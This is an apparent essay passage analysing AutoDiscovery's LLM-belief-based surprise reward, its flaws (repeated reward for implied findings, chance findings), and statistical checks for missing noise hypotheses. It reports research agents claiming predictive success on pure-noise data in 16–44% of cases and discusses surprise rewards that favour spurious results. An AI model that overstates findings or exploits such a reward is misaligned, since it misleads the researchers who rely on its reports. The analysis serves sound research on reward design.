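Scientist AI is still a proposal, but researchers already use AutoDiscovery, a system from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The user supplies a dataset but no question, and the system chooses which analyses to run based on how much earlier ones changed a language model's beliefs. Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026) describes the reward for these changes as quantifying "information gain". AutoDiscovery relies only on the answers a language model gives when asked what it believes, whereas standard experimental design uses an explicit list of hypotheses with probabilities for every possible result.

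### From answers to reward

In each round, as Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) explain in *AutoDiscovery*, a language model proposes an analysis and a hypothesis about how it will turn out. Further copies of the model write the code, run it and summarise the results. The system asks the model $n$ times whether the hypothesis is true without showing it the results, and $n$ times with them. If $k_0$ of the first answers and $k_1$ of the second are "true", the prior and posterior are

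$$\mathrm{Beta}(1+k_0,\;1+n-k_0)\quad\text{and}\quad\mathrm{Beta}(1+k_0+k_1,\;1+2n-k_0-k_1)$$

A Beta distribution is a standard way to express uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1, here how strongly the data support the hypothesis. The *Bayesian surprise* is the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior. The hypothesis counts as a surprise, and gets a reward of 1, only if the mean of the distribution crosses one half; otherwise the reward is 0.

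Suppose the language model answers "true" 6 times out of 30 without the results and 27 times out of 30 with them. The mean rises from 0.22 to 0.55, which earns the reward, and the KL divergence is 10.9 bits.

The rewards guide a search through a tree of hypotheses. The system gives priority to branches where a large share of hypotheses have been surprising, with a bonus for branches it has rarely visited. To extend a branch, the model is given the earlier results on that branch and proposes a new hypothesis.

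Agarwal and colleagues ran AutoDiscovery with GPT-4o on 21 datasets, with 500 hypotheses each. It found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods with the same reward, and came first on 17 of them. People with postgraduate degrees in technical subjects judged hypotheses from four of the datasets. They agreed that 67% of AutoDiscovery's surprises were surprising, compared with 11% when the search instead rewarded hypotheses that the model called surprising when asked directly.

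A revision in February 2026 replaced the yes-or-no answers with five grades from "definitely false" to "definitely true", scored from 0 to 1. It also replaced the KL divergence with the change in the mean and made the 0-or-1 reward continuous.

### Paying repeatedly for one finding

Suppose the model predicts that people with more schooling save more, but a dataset shows that they save less. The system then tests the same relationship among men, among women and among people over forty. The model can see the first result when it proposes these hypotheses, but not when the system elicits its prior. It therefore predicts each time that savings rise with schooling, and each result counts as a surprise.

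AutoDiscovery scores each hypothesis against the same frozen prior, so a finding can keep earning reward even when earlier findings already imply it. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues identified this fault in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026).

The limits on total information gain do not apply to such a reward, because they depend on each posterior becoming the next prior. A Bayesian who gives a claim a 20% probability and learns that it is true gains 2.3 bits. If a hundred other claims follow from it, the Bayesian gains nothing more by checking them. A reward that kept the prior for each of those claims fixed at 20% would count another 2.3 bits for each one.

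Agarwal and colleagues therefore compare the posterior with an updated prior, which the model states after seeing earlier hypotheses and their results. A hypothesis $H$ remains a surprise if

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_H\mid\text{its own result}]-\mathbb{E}[\theta_H\mid\text{earlier hypotheses and results}]\,\big|\;\ge\;0.3$$

where $\theta_H$ is the degree of support for $H$. They applied this to AutoDiscovery's hypotheses from five domains, including archaeology, freshwater fish and mortgage lending, with three runs of 200 hypotheses in each. GPT-5-mini stated the beliefs. With the frozen prior, a run contained 85.1 surprises on average. When the model first saw the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses, there were 31.8 fewer. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that 37.5% of the original surprises were spurious.

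That figure is net. The updated prior removed 53.5% of the original surprises, but it also created new ones equal to 16% of the original number, where earlier findings led the model to expect the wrong result. The measure can also overstate how well the model anticipates results. If the earlier findings only make the model less confident, its prior moves towards 0.5. That is within 0.3 of any posterior between 0.2 and 0.8, so a surprise can disappear without the model predicting the result.

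The researchers also asked experts in neuroscience and social science to assess 50 hypotheses in each field, showing them the five most similar earlier hypotheses and their results. Of the hypotheses AutoDiscovery had classified as surprising, the experts judged 29.54% in neuroscience (13 of 44) and 25% in social science (8 of 32) to be substantially implied by earlier findings. With so few cases, the true shares could plausibly be from about 13% to 44%. The paper's appendix on the study is still empty, so it is unclear how many experts took part or how often they agreed.

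This fault resembles noise attraction only in that the reward fails to fade. The repeated findings about schooling and savings may all be real and perfectly predictable. AutoDiscovery's beliefs do not accumulate from one hypothesis to the next, so it would be rewarded repeatedly even if the language model understood the data perfectly well after the first result. The agent with two fair coins, by contrast, updated its beliefs after every flip and kept gaining information because all its hypotheses were wrong. AutoDiscovery is more like the agent that could not work out the seed of a pseudorandom television, and whose beliefs therefore stayed the same after every frame.

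### Changing the reward and changing the search

Agarwal and colleagues tried the obvious repair, which is to reward surprise relative to the updated prior. The search tested different hypotheses but found nearly the same number of surprises, by the new measure, as it had with the original reward. One reason is that the reward affects only which branch the system extends. The system then picks at random from several hypotheses already proposed for that branch. It also gets the reward only after it has analyzed a redundant hypothesis.

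They then changed how the system picks a hypothesis:

- It skips any hypothesis for which the earlier results move the model's prior by more than 0.2, since they probably already reveal the answer.
- Among the rest, it picks the one whose text is least similar to the hypotheses it has already tested.
- It discards near-duplicates during the search, where the original system removed them only at the end.

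In runs of 500 hypotheses on the same five domains, the new search produced 30.62% more surprises under the updated prior, or about 41 more per run. Much of this gain came from discarding duplicates. When the original search also discarded duplicates, the gain was 13.37%, or about 21 surprises.

HypAgent, from *Searching for What Matters* (2026), avoids redundancy without eliciting the model's beliefs. It subtracts from the data whatever its accepted hypotheses already explain and searches the remainder. When the researchers switched this step off, duplicates rose by 68.8%.

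### Chance findings

An updated prior does not protect the system from chance findings. Suppose someone shuffles the savings column, so that it has no real relationship with any other column. The system then tests 500 hypotheses about savings, each at the usual 5% significance level, and about 25 look significant by chance. If the model gives one of these 25 hypotheses a 20% probability before the test and 90% after seeing the significant result, its beliefs change as they did in the first example, and the search earns a reward.

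Earlier results do not help the model anticipate these findings, because a chance pattern in one part of the data is little help in predicting unrelated parts. Earlier results may even make the findings more surprising. After hundreds of failed tests, the model should expect the next one to fail too, so a significant result changes its belief more. The model needs the hypothesis that some tests succeed by chance, under which it should expect 25 significant results in 500.

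Failed tests can also earn rewards. If a model assigns a high probability to the claim that schooling predicts savings, finding no relationship in the shuffled column will count as a surprise. Agarwal and colleagues report that more of AutoDiscovery's surprises went from belief to disbelief than the other way. With a frozen prior, one plausible but false claim after another would produce a surprise when tested, and the search would favour the branch that contained them. This would be noise attraction in the full sense, since the column is random and the reward never fades. With an updated prior, the failures should soon stop being surprising, leaving only the chance successes to earn rewards. Neither AutoDiscovery paper tests the system on a shuffled column.

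The system can also test a claim in many ways, and its instructions encourage it to combine columns, try complex statistical tests and look at subsets of the data. If it tries five independent analyses of a false claim and keeps the best, the chance of a significant result rises from 5% to 23%. A significant result should then raise the probability of a claim from 20% to only about 52%, even if a real effect would always produce one. A model that treats the reported analysis as the only one makes the same mistake as the agent that underestimated the noise of its scale.

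Neither paper describes correcting for the number of tests or holding out data to check the findings. Agarwal and colleagues checked 175 hypotheses from one dataset, and judged 98.6% of the experiments valid and 98.0% of the programs faithful to their plans. But a valid experiment with a correct program can still produce a chance finding. The agreement with human judges does not rule out chance findings either, because a false finding can surprise people as much as a true one.

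The new search could increase the share of chance findings. Earlier results may help predict a real pattern, because real patterns often have consequences elsewhere in the data, but chance patterns usually have none and so are more likely to pass a filter that removes predictable hypotheses. The filter also makes the system less likely to retest a doubtful finding. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their method may suppress hypotheses worth revisiting when the evidence is stronger or conflicting.

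*Searching for What Matters* independently tests AutoDiscovery's accuracy. The researchers built 15 artificial datasets with 351 known causal mechanisms and checked each proposed hypothesis by intervening in the simulation. A hypothesis also failed if it misstated the size of an effect by more than 10%. Only 21% of AutoDiscovery's distinct hypotheses passed, and it recovered 38% of the mechanisms. Chance probably explains few of these errors, because the datasets had between one and ten million rows. The researchers suggest that rewarding surprise may favour unexpected associations over real but unsurprising causes.

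The best evidence on how agents respond to chance comes from other systems. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave four research agents simulated samples of 700 months of investment returns and eight possible predictors. In 110 of the samples, nothing predicted the returns. The agents reported in 16% to 44% of these samples that they could predict returns better than a simple average, whereas a standard test corrected for multiple comparisons found a predictor in 8%.

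Liu then told three of the agents to report success only if the result was significant at the 5% level after accounting for everything they had tried. False reports fell to between 0% and 3%, but the agents also missed more real predictors. Claude Opus 5.5's detection rate for the strongest kind of predictor fell from 74% of samples to 45%, and GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from 59% to 6%. These agents were not rewarded for surprise. Such a reward would further favor the samples with false findings.

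So far, checks on AutoDiscovery's findings have come from outside the system. In a large public collection of cancer data, AutoDiscovery found signs of a stronger immune response in invasive lobular breast cancer than doctors had expected. Ai2 (2026) reports that researchers then confirmed the finding in an independent group of patients and by laboratory analysis of tumour samples. This is good evidence for that finding, but the search had assigned its reward before anyone looked at the second group.

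### Stated beliefs and posteriors

The 10.9 bits in the first example are far more than a yes-or-no claim could provide. If the model gives the claim a probability of 0.22, proving it true would yield only 2.2 bits, and a rise to 0.55 yields 0.37 bits. The figure is larger because AutoDiscovery treats each of the model's answers as a separate piece of data. With 10 answers before the result and 10 after, in the same proportions, the divergence would be 3.5 bits. The extra bits come from asking the model the same question more often, since the dataset and the result would be the same.

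The same convention determines how much weight the evidence gets. Because the system queries the model equally often before and after showing it the evidence, the posterior mean is roughly the average of the two sets of answers. A study of 80 patients therefore gets the same weight as a study of a million, unless the model's answers reflect the difference in size.

Agarwal and colleagues defend this rule with a test on GPT-4o. The model was 96% confident that health strongly predicts lifespan. After it read 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its own answers fell to 51%, while the formula gave 74%. The researchers conclude that the model ignores its prior and needs the formula to restore it. But if the mixed evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, Bayes' rule leaves the probability at 96%. The formula gives a lower figure because it treats the answers as observations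 of a degree of support, and mixed evidence would move that degree towards one half.

The way one asks a language model for its beliefs affects whether its answers form a consistent set of probabilities. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models about related events, such as a film's rating exceeding various thresholds. When they asked in separate conversations, the answers broke basic rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Violations were much rarer within one conversation, at 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. AutoDiscovery collects its answers separately, so some apparent changes of belief may only reflect this inconsistency.

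He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether a language model's current belief predicts how that belief will change next, which it would not for a Bayesian. They found that the models' beliefs tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. A model with a frozen prior fails a similar test, because anyone who remembers the first surprise about schooling and savings can predict which way the model's belief will move when it sees the next group.

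More capable models can do much better. Filbry and colleagues gave models a set of fictional proteins to identify, along with the probability of every experimental result. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models updated poorly, and their final probability for the correct protein was more than 30 percentage points below that of an exact Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, they came close to the exact posterior in the simpler version of the task. In the harder version, Gemini 2.5 Pro came close once it could also run code.

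In that test, however, the correct protein was always on the list and the model knew how noisy each experiment was. AutoDiscovery's model has to judge for itself how often a dataset and a long search will produce a false result. If it misjudged that rate, chance findings would keep surprising it even if its Bayesian updating were perfect.

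## Detecting a missing noise hypothesis and limiting its effect

If a language model predicted 25 chance successes in 500 tests, those successes would no longer be surprising. Similarly, when an agent has an explicit list of hypotheses, designers can add one that describes the noise. If they don't know which description is missing, they can look for symptoms, such as gains that keep exceeding the agent's forecasts. They can also limit how much reward the agent gets from a source or how often it can observe that source.

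### A hypothesis that describes the noise

We can give the agent with two fair coins, which kept switching between hypotheses A and B, a third hypothesis that both coins are fair. This hypothesis has a prior probability of 1%, and A and B split the rest equally. The agent still flips coin 1 when A is ahead of B and coin 2 when B is ahead, so neither stays ahead of the other. A and B each predict poorly on half the flips (a divergence of 0.515 bits) and well on the other half (0.015 bits), so the fair-coins hypothesis gains an average of 0.265 bits per flip on both.

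The extra hypothesis starts 6.6 bits behind A and B combined, and it has to make up about 0.6 bits more because A and B together predict slightly better than either does alone. It reaches even odds after about 27 flips on average, and after 100 flips the odds in its favour are typically around 600,000 to 1. The limit $H_0/w$ now applies again and is 107 bits. Without the extra hypothesis, the sum of the expected gains passed 107 bits after about 1,100 flips and kept growing.

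A small prior delays the draw only slightly. Halving the prior adds about four flips, and even a prior of one in a million would need only about 78.

The noise hypothesis has to predict better than the hypotheses it competes with, but it doesn't have to be exactly right. For a source that the agent cannot influence, Shalizi gives the general rule that a hypothesis loses posterior weight exponentially, at a rate equal to its divergence from the truth minus that of the best hypothesis. The same calculation works for the two coins if we weight each coin's divergence by the proportion of flips it gets. The table shows what happens if the noise hypothesis gives both coins the same wrong probability of heads, again with a 1% prior.

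| Heads according to the noise hypothesis | Gain on A and B per flip (bits) | Flips to draw level |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.265 | 27 |
| 60% | 0.235 | 31 |
| 70% | 0.139 | 52 |
| 80% | −0.057 | never |

With the 80% hypothesis, the agent eventually rejects the only description that treats the coins as noise, and it keeps switching between A and B.

Designers could avoid guessing by adding a hypothesis that covers everything else. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2010) warn that adding a "none of the above" hypothesis is not a minor technical fix. To update it, the agent needs to know how probable the data are if its other hypotheses are all false, but "something else" makes no specific predictions. Even if the agent could calculate that probability, adding the hypothesis would change the posterior substantially. The hypothesis "both coins are fair"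 avoids the difficulty because it makes definite predictions.

Inq's model class contains all computable environments, so it includes every computable kind of noise without a designer having to list each one. Cohen and colleagues give each environment a prior that shrinks exponentially with the length of the shortest program that produces it. Simple kinds of noise have short programs, so they start with useful prior weight. But no computable agent can match Inq's guarantee for this class.

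The reason is easiest to see for an agent that only predicts zeros and ones. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, suppose that a program could compute the predictions of such a universal class. A second program could then run the first and always output the symbol with the lower predicted probability. Each symbol would have a predicted probability of at most one half, so the first $t$ symbols together would have a probability of at most $2^{-t}$. But the second program is also in the class, with some fixed prior weight, and the predicted probability of its output cannot fall below that weight. These two bounds contradict each other once $t$ is large enough, so no program can compute the predictions.

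The same construction works against any computable predictor. Some deterministic source will give it at least 1 bit of surprisal per symbol forever, so its hypothesis class must lack that source. Leike and Hutter also show that a procedure can approach a nearly optimal plan for an information-seeking agent that looks a finite number of steps ahead, provided it runs long enough. There is no general way to tell when it has.

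A noise hypothesis can make an agent mistake a learnable source for noise. Suppose each coin lands the same way as on its previous flip 90% of the time. Heads and tails are still equally frequent, so the fair-coins hypothesis still predicts the flips better than A and B, and the agent stops seeking out the coins. A hypothesis that based each prediction on the coin's previous flip would be right 90% of the time and save 0.53 bits per flip. Networks that estimate the noise and subtract it from the reward have the same weakness.

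### Comparing gains with forecasts

If an agent's model is correct, its information gains should match its forecasts on average. Without the fair-coins hypothesis, the agent with two coins forecasts 0.095 bits per flip but gains 0.149. Over 100 flips, it forecasts 9.5 bits and typically gains about 15. Based on its own predictions at each step, the difference should usually be only about 1 bit. The discrepancy reaches three standard deviations after about 30 flips, so this test is almost as quick as adding the right hypothesis, and nobody needs to know what that hypothesis is.

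Nott, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences*, turn the comparison into a formal test. They use the model, before updating it on the real data, to simulate many data sets, and calculate the information gain from each. The test result is the share of simulated gains at least as large as the gain from the real data. Calculating a new posterior for every simulated data set is demanding for a complex model, so they suggest approximations that need less computation.

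However, they designed the test for a different fault, a prior that gives too little weight to the truth. An agent that gives the true hypothesis a prior of 1% and a single alternative 99% has only 0.08 bits of prior entropy, but it gains 6.6 bits by the time it is certain of the truth. The test would therefore raise an alarm even though the class is well specified. More data can help tell the cases apart, because the excess from a poor prior stops growing once the agent has found the truth, while the excess for the agent with two coins grows by 0.054 bits on every flip.

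Cosmologists have used the comparison on real data. *Information Gains from Cosmic Microwave Background Experiments* (2014) introduced a measure called Surprise, the realised gain minus the expected gain. In *Quantifying Concordance in Cosmology* (2015), Seehars, Grandis and colleagues applied it to data from WMAP and Planck, two satellites that mapped radiation left over from the early universe. They interpret a large discrepancy as a systematic effect missing from both the cosmological model and the measurement model.

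The 2013 Planck results were 17.6 bits more surprising than expected from the WMAP results, a disagreement at 99.8% confidence. Replacing the 2013 results with Planck's 2015 release lowered the figure to −5.1 bits, and the disagreement disappeared. The change between the two Planck releases had a Surprise of 56.3 bits. A system rewarded for realised gain would have received more reward from that revision than from the original disagreement.

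Agreement between the expected and realised gains doesn't prove that the model is right. The coating model in the laboratory with the drifting detector was wrong but perfectly calibrated. Two errors can also cancel each other out. The agent that wrongly believed a stone's weight was changing gained slightly less than it forecast. If the true noise variance were 5% larger than the agent assumed, the two gains would agree exactly, at 0.072 bits per reading, and neither would ever decline.

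### An account for each source

A designer can also add up the information the agent expects to gain from each source over time. An agent with a fixed list of hypotheses predicts that this total will average no more than its prior entropy, by the first of the earlier limits. For the agent with only A and B, that is 1 bit. A total that is never negative and averages at most 1 bit has at most a 1% probability of exceeding 100 bits. This 1% limit applies to the agent's own probability, which averages over A and B, so the limit is 2% if one of them is true.

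The agent passes 100 bits after about 1,060 flips. After 10,000 flips it has reached 950 bits, which would have a probability of at most 0.2% if A or B were true. This is strong evidence against the class, and the agent only has to keep a running total to get it. But this test takes far longer than comparing gains with forecasts, because it uses only the average and ignores everything else the model predicts.

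The designer has to wait longer before suspecting a larger class, because an agent with many hypotheses can keep overestimating what it will learn even when the right one is among them. For 1,000 equally probable hypotheses about a single source, the limit that Lattimore and colleagues proved is about 560 bits. If the designer wants at most a 10% chance of a false alarm, the account has to reach 5,600 bits before the alarm is raised. An adjustable parameter has no fixed limit, so the designer has to compare the account with the expected logarithmic growth.

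The account fails completely when the model wrongly assumes drift. After 10,000 readings of the stone, it stands at about 720 bits, as the agent would have predicted at the start. Every gain looks legitimate because the agent thinks it is only replacing certainty lost to drift. Subtracting these supposed losses would keep the balance low forever and hide the problem. Flagging every source whose gain depends on such losses would catch the false drift, but it would also flag every source that really drifts.

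### Checks from outside the update

Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses in the class with one another and cannot show that they are all bad. Box (1982), in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, therefore distinguishes estimation from criticism, following an argument he had set out in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980). If $\theta$ stands for the unknown quantities and $y$ for the data, a model with assumptions $A$ splits into two factors:

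$$p(y,\theta\mid A)=p(\theta\mid y,A)\;p(y\mid A)$$

We estimate $\theta$ from the posterior, $p(\theta\mid y,A)$, and check the assumptions $A$ with the prediction $p(y\mid A)$, which gives the probability of the data if those assumptions are true.

In Box's example, a scientist expects a success rate of around 20%, with a prior worth 20 earlier trials, and then runs ten more. Three successes have a predicted probability of 17%, so nothing looks wrong. Eight or more would have a predicted probability of about 0.13%. Yet the posterior after eight successes would look just as orderly as after three, with its centre at 40% instead of 23%, so a scientist who looked only at the posterior would have no warning.

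The agent with two coins would fail an even simpler check, which compares the predicted and actual number of heads and doesn't require measuring information. Over 100 flips, the agent typically predicts about 24 heads, with a standard deviation of 4, but gets about 50.

Gelman and Shalizi recommend checking a model after fitting it. In a *posterior predictive check*, the statistician simulates new data sets from the fitted model and looks for systematic differences from the real data. Gelman and colleagues did this with a model of American voting in which income had the same effect in every state. Graphs of the data against the fitted lines showed that this assumption was wrong. Using a larger model, they found that the gap between rich and poor voters was much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. Posterior probabilities had not identified the larger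 model because it was not yet among the options.

Such checks work only if they look for the right pattern. For the stone with the false drift, the sizes of the errors can match the forecast, but their order still differs slightly from what it predicts. The agent's estimate follows each noisy reading too closely, so an error in one direction is a little more likely to be followed by one in the other. The correlation between successive errors is only about −0.05, so establishing it at three standard deviations takes some 4,000 readings. For the drifting detector, no check on the coating's readings can help, so the laboratory has to measure the reference tile.

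### Whether a check can itself be Bayesian

Gelman and Shalizi call their procedure "non-Bayesian checking of Bayesian models". They regard it as essential because a Bayesian agent has to be certain that one of its hypotheses is true, while the scientist knows that all of the hypotheses are approximations. A check can reject a model even if nobody has a replacement.

Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, agrees that checking is necessary but objects to rejecting a model without an alternative. He fitted a straight line to 50 points that came from a curve with occasional outliers. He measured curvature by comparing the two end points with the two middle ones. Data simulated from the straight-line model had at least as much curvature as the original points 11.6% of the time, too often to reject the line. He then fitted a model that allowed for curvature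 and outliers. Its curvature coefficient had a 95% interval of 0.20 to 0.26, clearly above zero.

Kruschke concludes that analysts should turn a suspicion into a larger model and evaluate it with Bayes' rule. He adds that they could otherwise keep trying different measures until one gives the answer they want. This is a fair warning about arbitrary measures, but the measure he tried used only four of the 50 points, so its failure is little evidence against better ones. He could also propose the larger model only because he had already seen the curve in a graph. He suggests that even seeing the curve could be Bayesian, if human perception works by weighing possible patterns against what the eye sees.

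In *Rejoinder to discussion of 'Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics'*, Gelman and Shalizi (2013) concede that Kruschke may be right about this. They ask how an artificial intelligence could run such checks without a "homunculus" to judge the differences between predicted and observed data. They can just about imagine a program that builds larger models from a stock of parts, but they think judging the differences is harder to automate. They also admit that they have no settled rule for when a discrepancy is large enough to matter.

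Part of the dispute is about labels. Gelman later described predictive checks as falsification within "a fully Bayesian environment". Mayo (2016), a philosopher of statistics, discusses this remark in *Gelman at the PSA*. She sees the approach as a kind of error statistics, which judges a claim by how well a test would have exposed its errors.

The more practical disagreement is over whether probabilities can cover every uncertainty. French, a self-described Bayesian, would like them to, but argues in *Bayesian Statistics in Scientific Induction* (2025) that how well a model matches the world is a matter of judgement that no probability inside the model can express. For an information-seeking agent, this means that something outside its list of hypotheses has to detect that the list is inadequate. Once somebody has proposed an addition, such as the fair-coins hypothesis, Kruschke's method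 is the better way to test it.

An automatic check also needs a sensible threshold. With enough data, any useful approximation will fail some test, and an agent that discarded every imperfect model would have none left. Gelman (2008), in *Comment*, assumes that the model is wrong and uses checks to find out how it differs from the data, instead of setting a fixed rejection rate.

### Named questions and spending caps

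A designer can also reward the agent only for information about chosen quantities. Nott and colleagues note that one can measure the change in belief about a single quantity instead of the whole model. Suppose we add an unrelated third coin to the two fair coins and reward the agent only for learning about the third coin's probability of heads. The agent then has no reason to flip the fair coins, even if its beliefs about them keep changing.

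This fails when the model treats the noise as evidence about the named question. For example, an agent rewarded for learning the reflectance of coating 1 would still take most of its readings there.

A reward limited to named questions also excludes discoveries that nobody asked for. Box advises anyone prospecting for silver not to ignore gold. In his manufacturing example, an experiment failed to increase a product's yield but found conditions that gave the same yield in half the time. The company could then double its output without the costly plant extension it had planned. A reward for information about yield alone would have given this finding no value.

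A cap on observations limits the damage even if nobody understands the cause. If the laboratory allows at most 50 readings per coating, coating 1 gets 50 of the 1,000 readings instead of at least 800, and the stable coatings get at least 47 each. When the detector is at fault, the laboratory loses almost nothing by stopping at 50 readings of coating 1.

If the coating really does change, the cap leaves the agent much less certain of the coating's reflectance. Continued readings would keep the uncertainty at about 0.3 times the random error of a reading, but after 750 further changes without a reading, it would be about 2.8 times that error. A cap can also stop an agent too early when a source takes a long time to learn, like the television with 200 separate pixel probabilities.

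The most serious loss occurs when an agent gives up on a source that stays surprising because the right theory does not exist yet. Gelman and Shalizi point out that physicists around 1900 knew of several results that Newtonian physics could not explain, including anomalies in Mercury's orbit and the photoelectric effect. These results showed that the theory had serious problems before relativity or quantum mechanics could replace it. An agent with only Newtonian hypotheses and a strict cap would have stopped observing Mercury, and one with a flexible enough noise hypothesis might have attributed the anomaly to measurement error.

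A cap that pauses observation for a check avoids part of this loss. Suppose the laboratory measures the reference tile after every 50 readings of coating 1. Over 800 readings this takes 16 extra measurements, less than 2% of the budget. If the detector is drifting, the squared errors on the tile will average about five times those from a stable detector. If the tile's readings stay normal, the change is probably in the coating, so the laboratory has a reason to continue.
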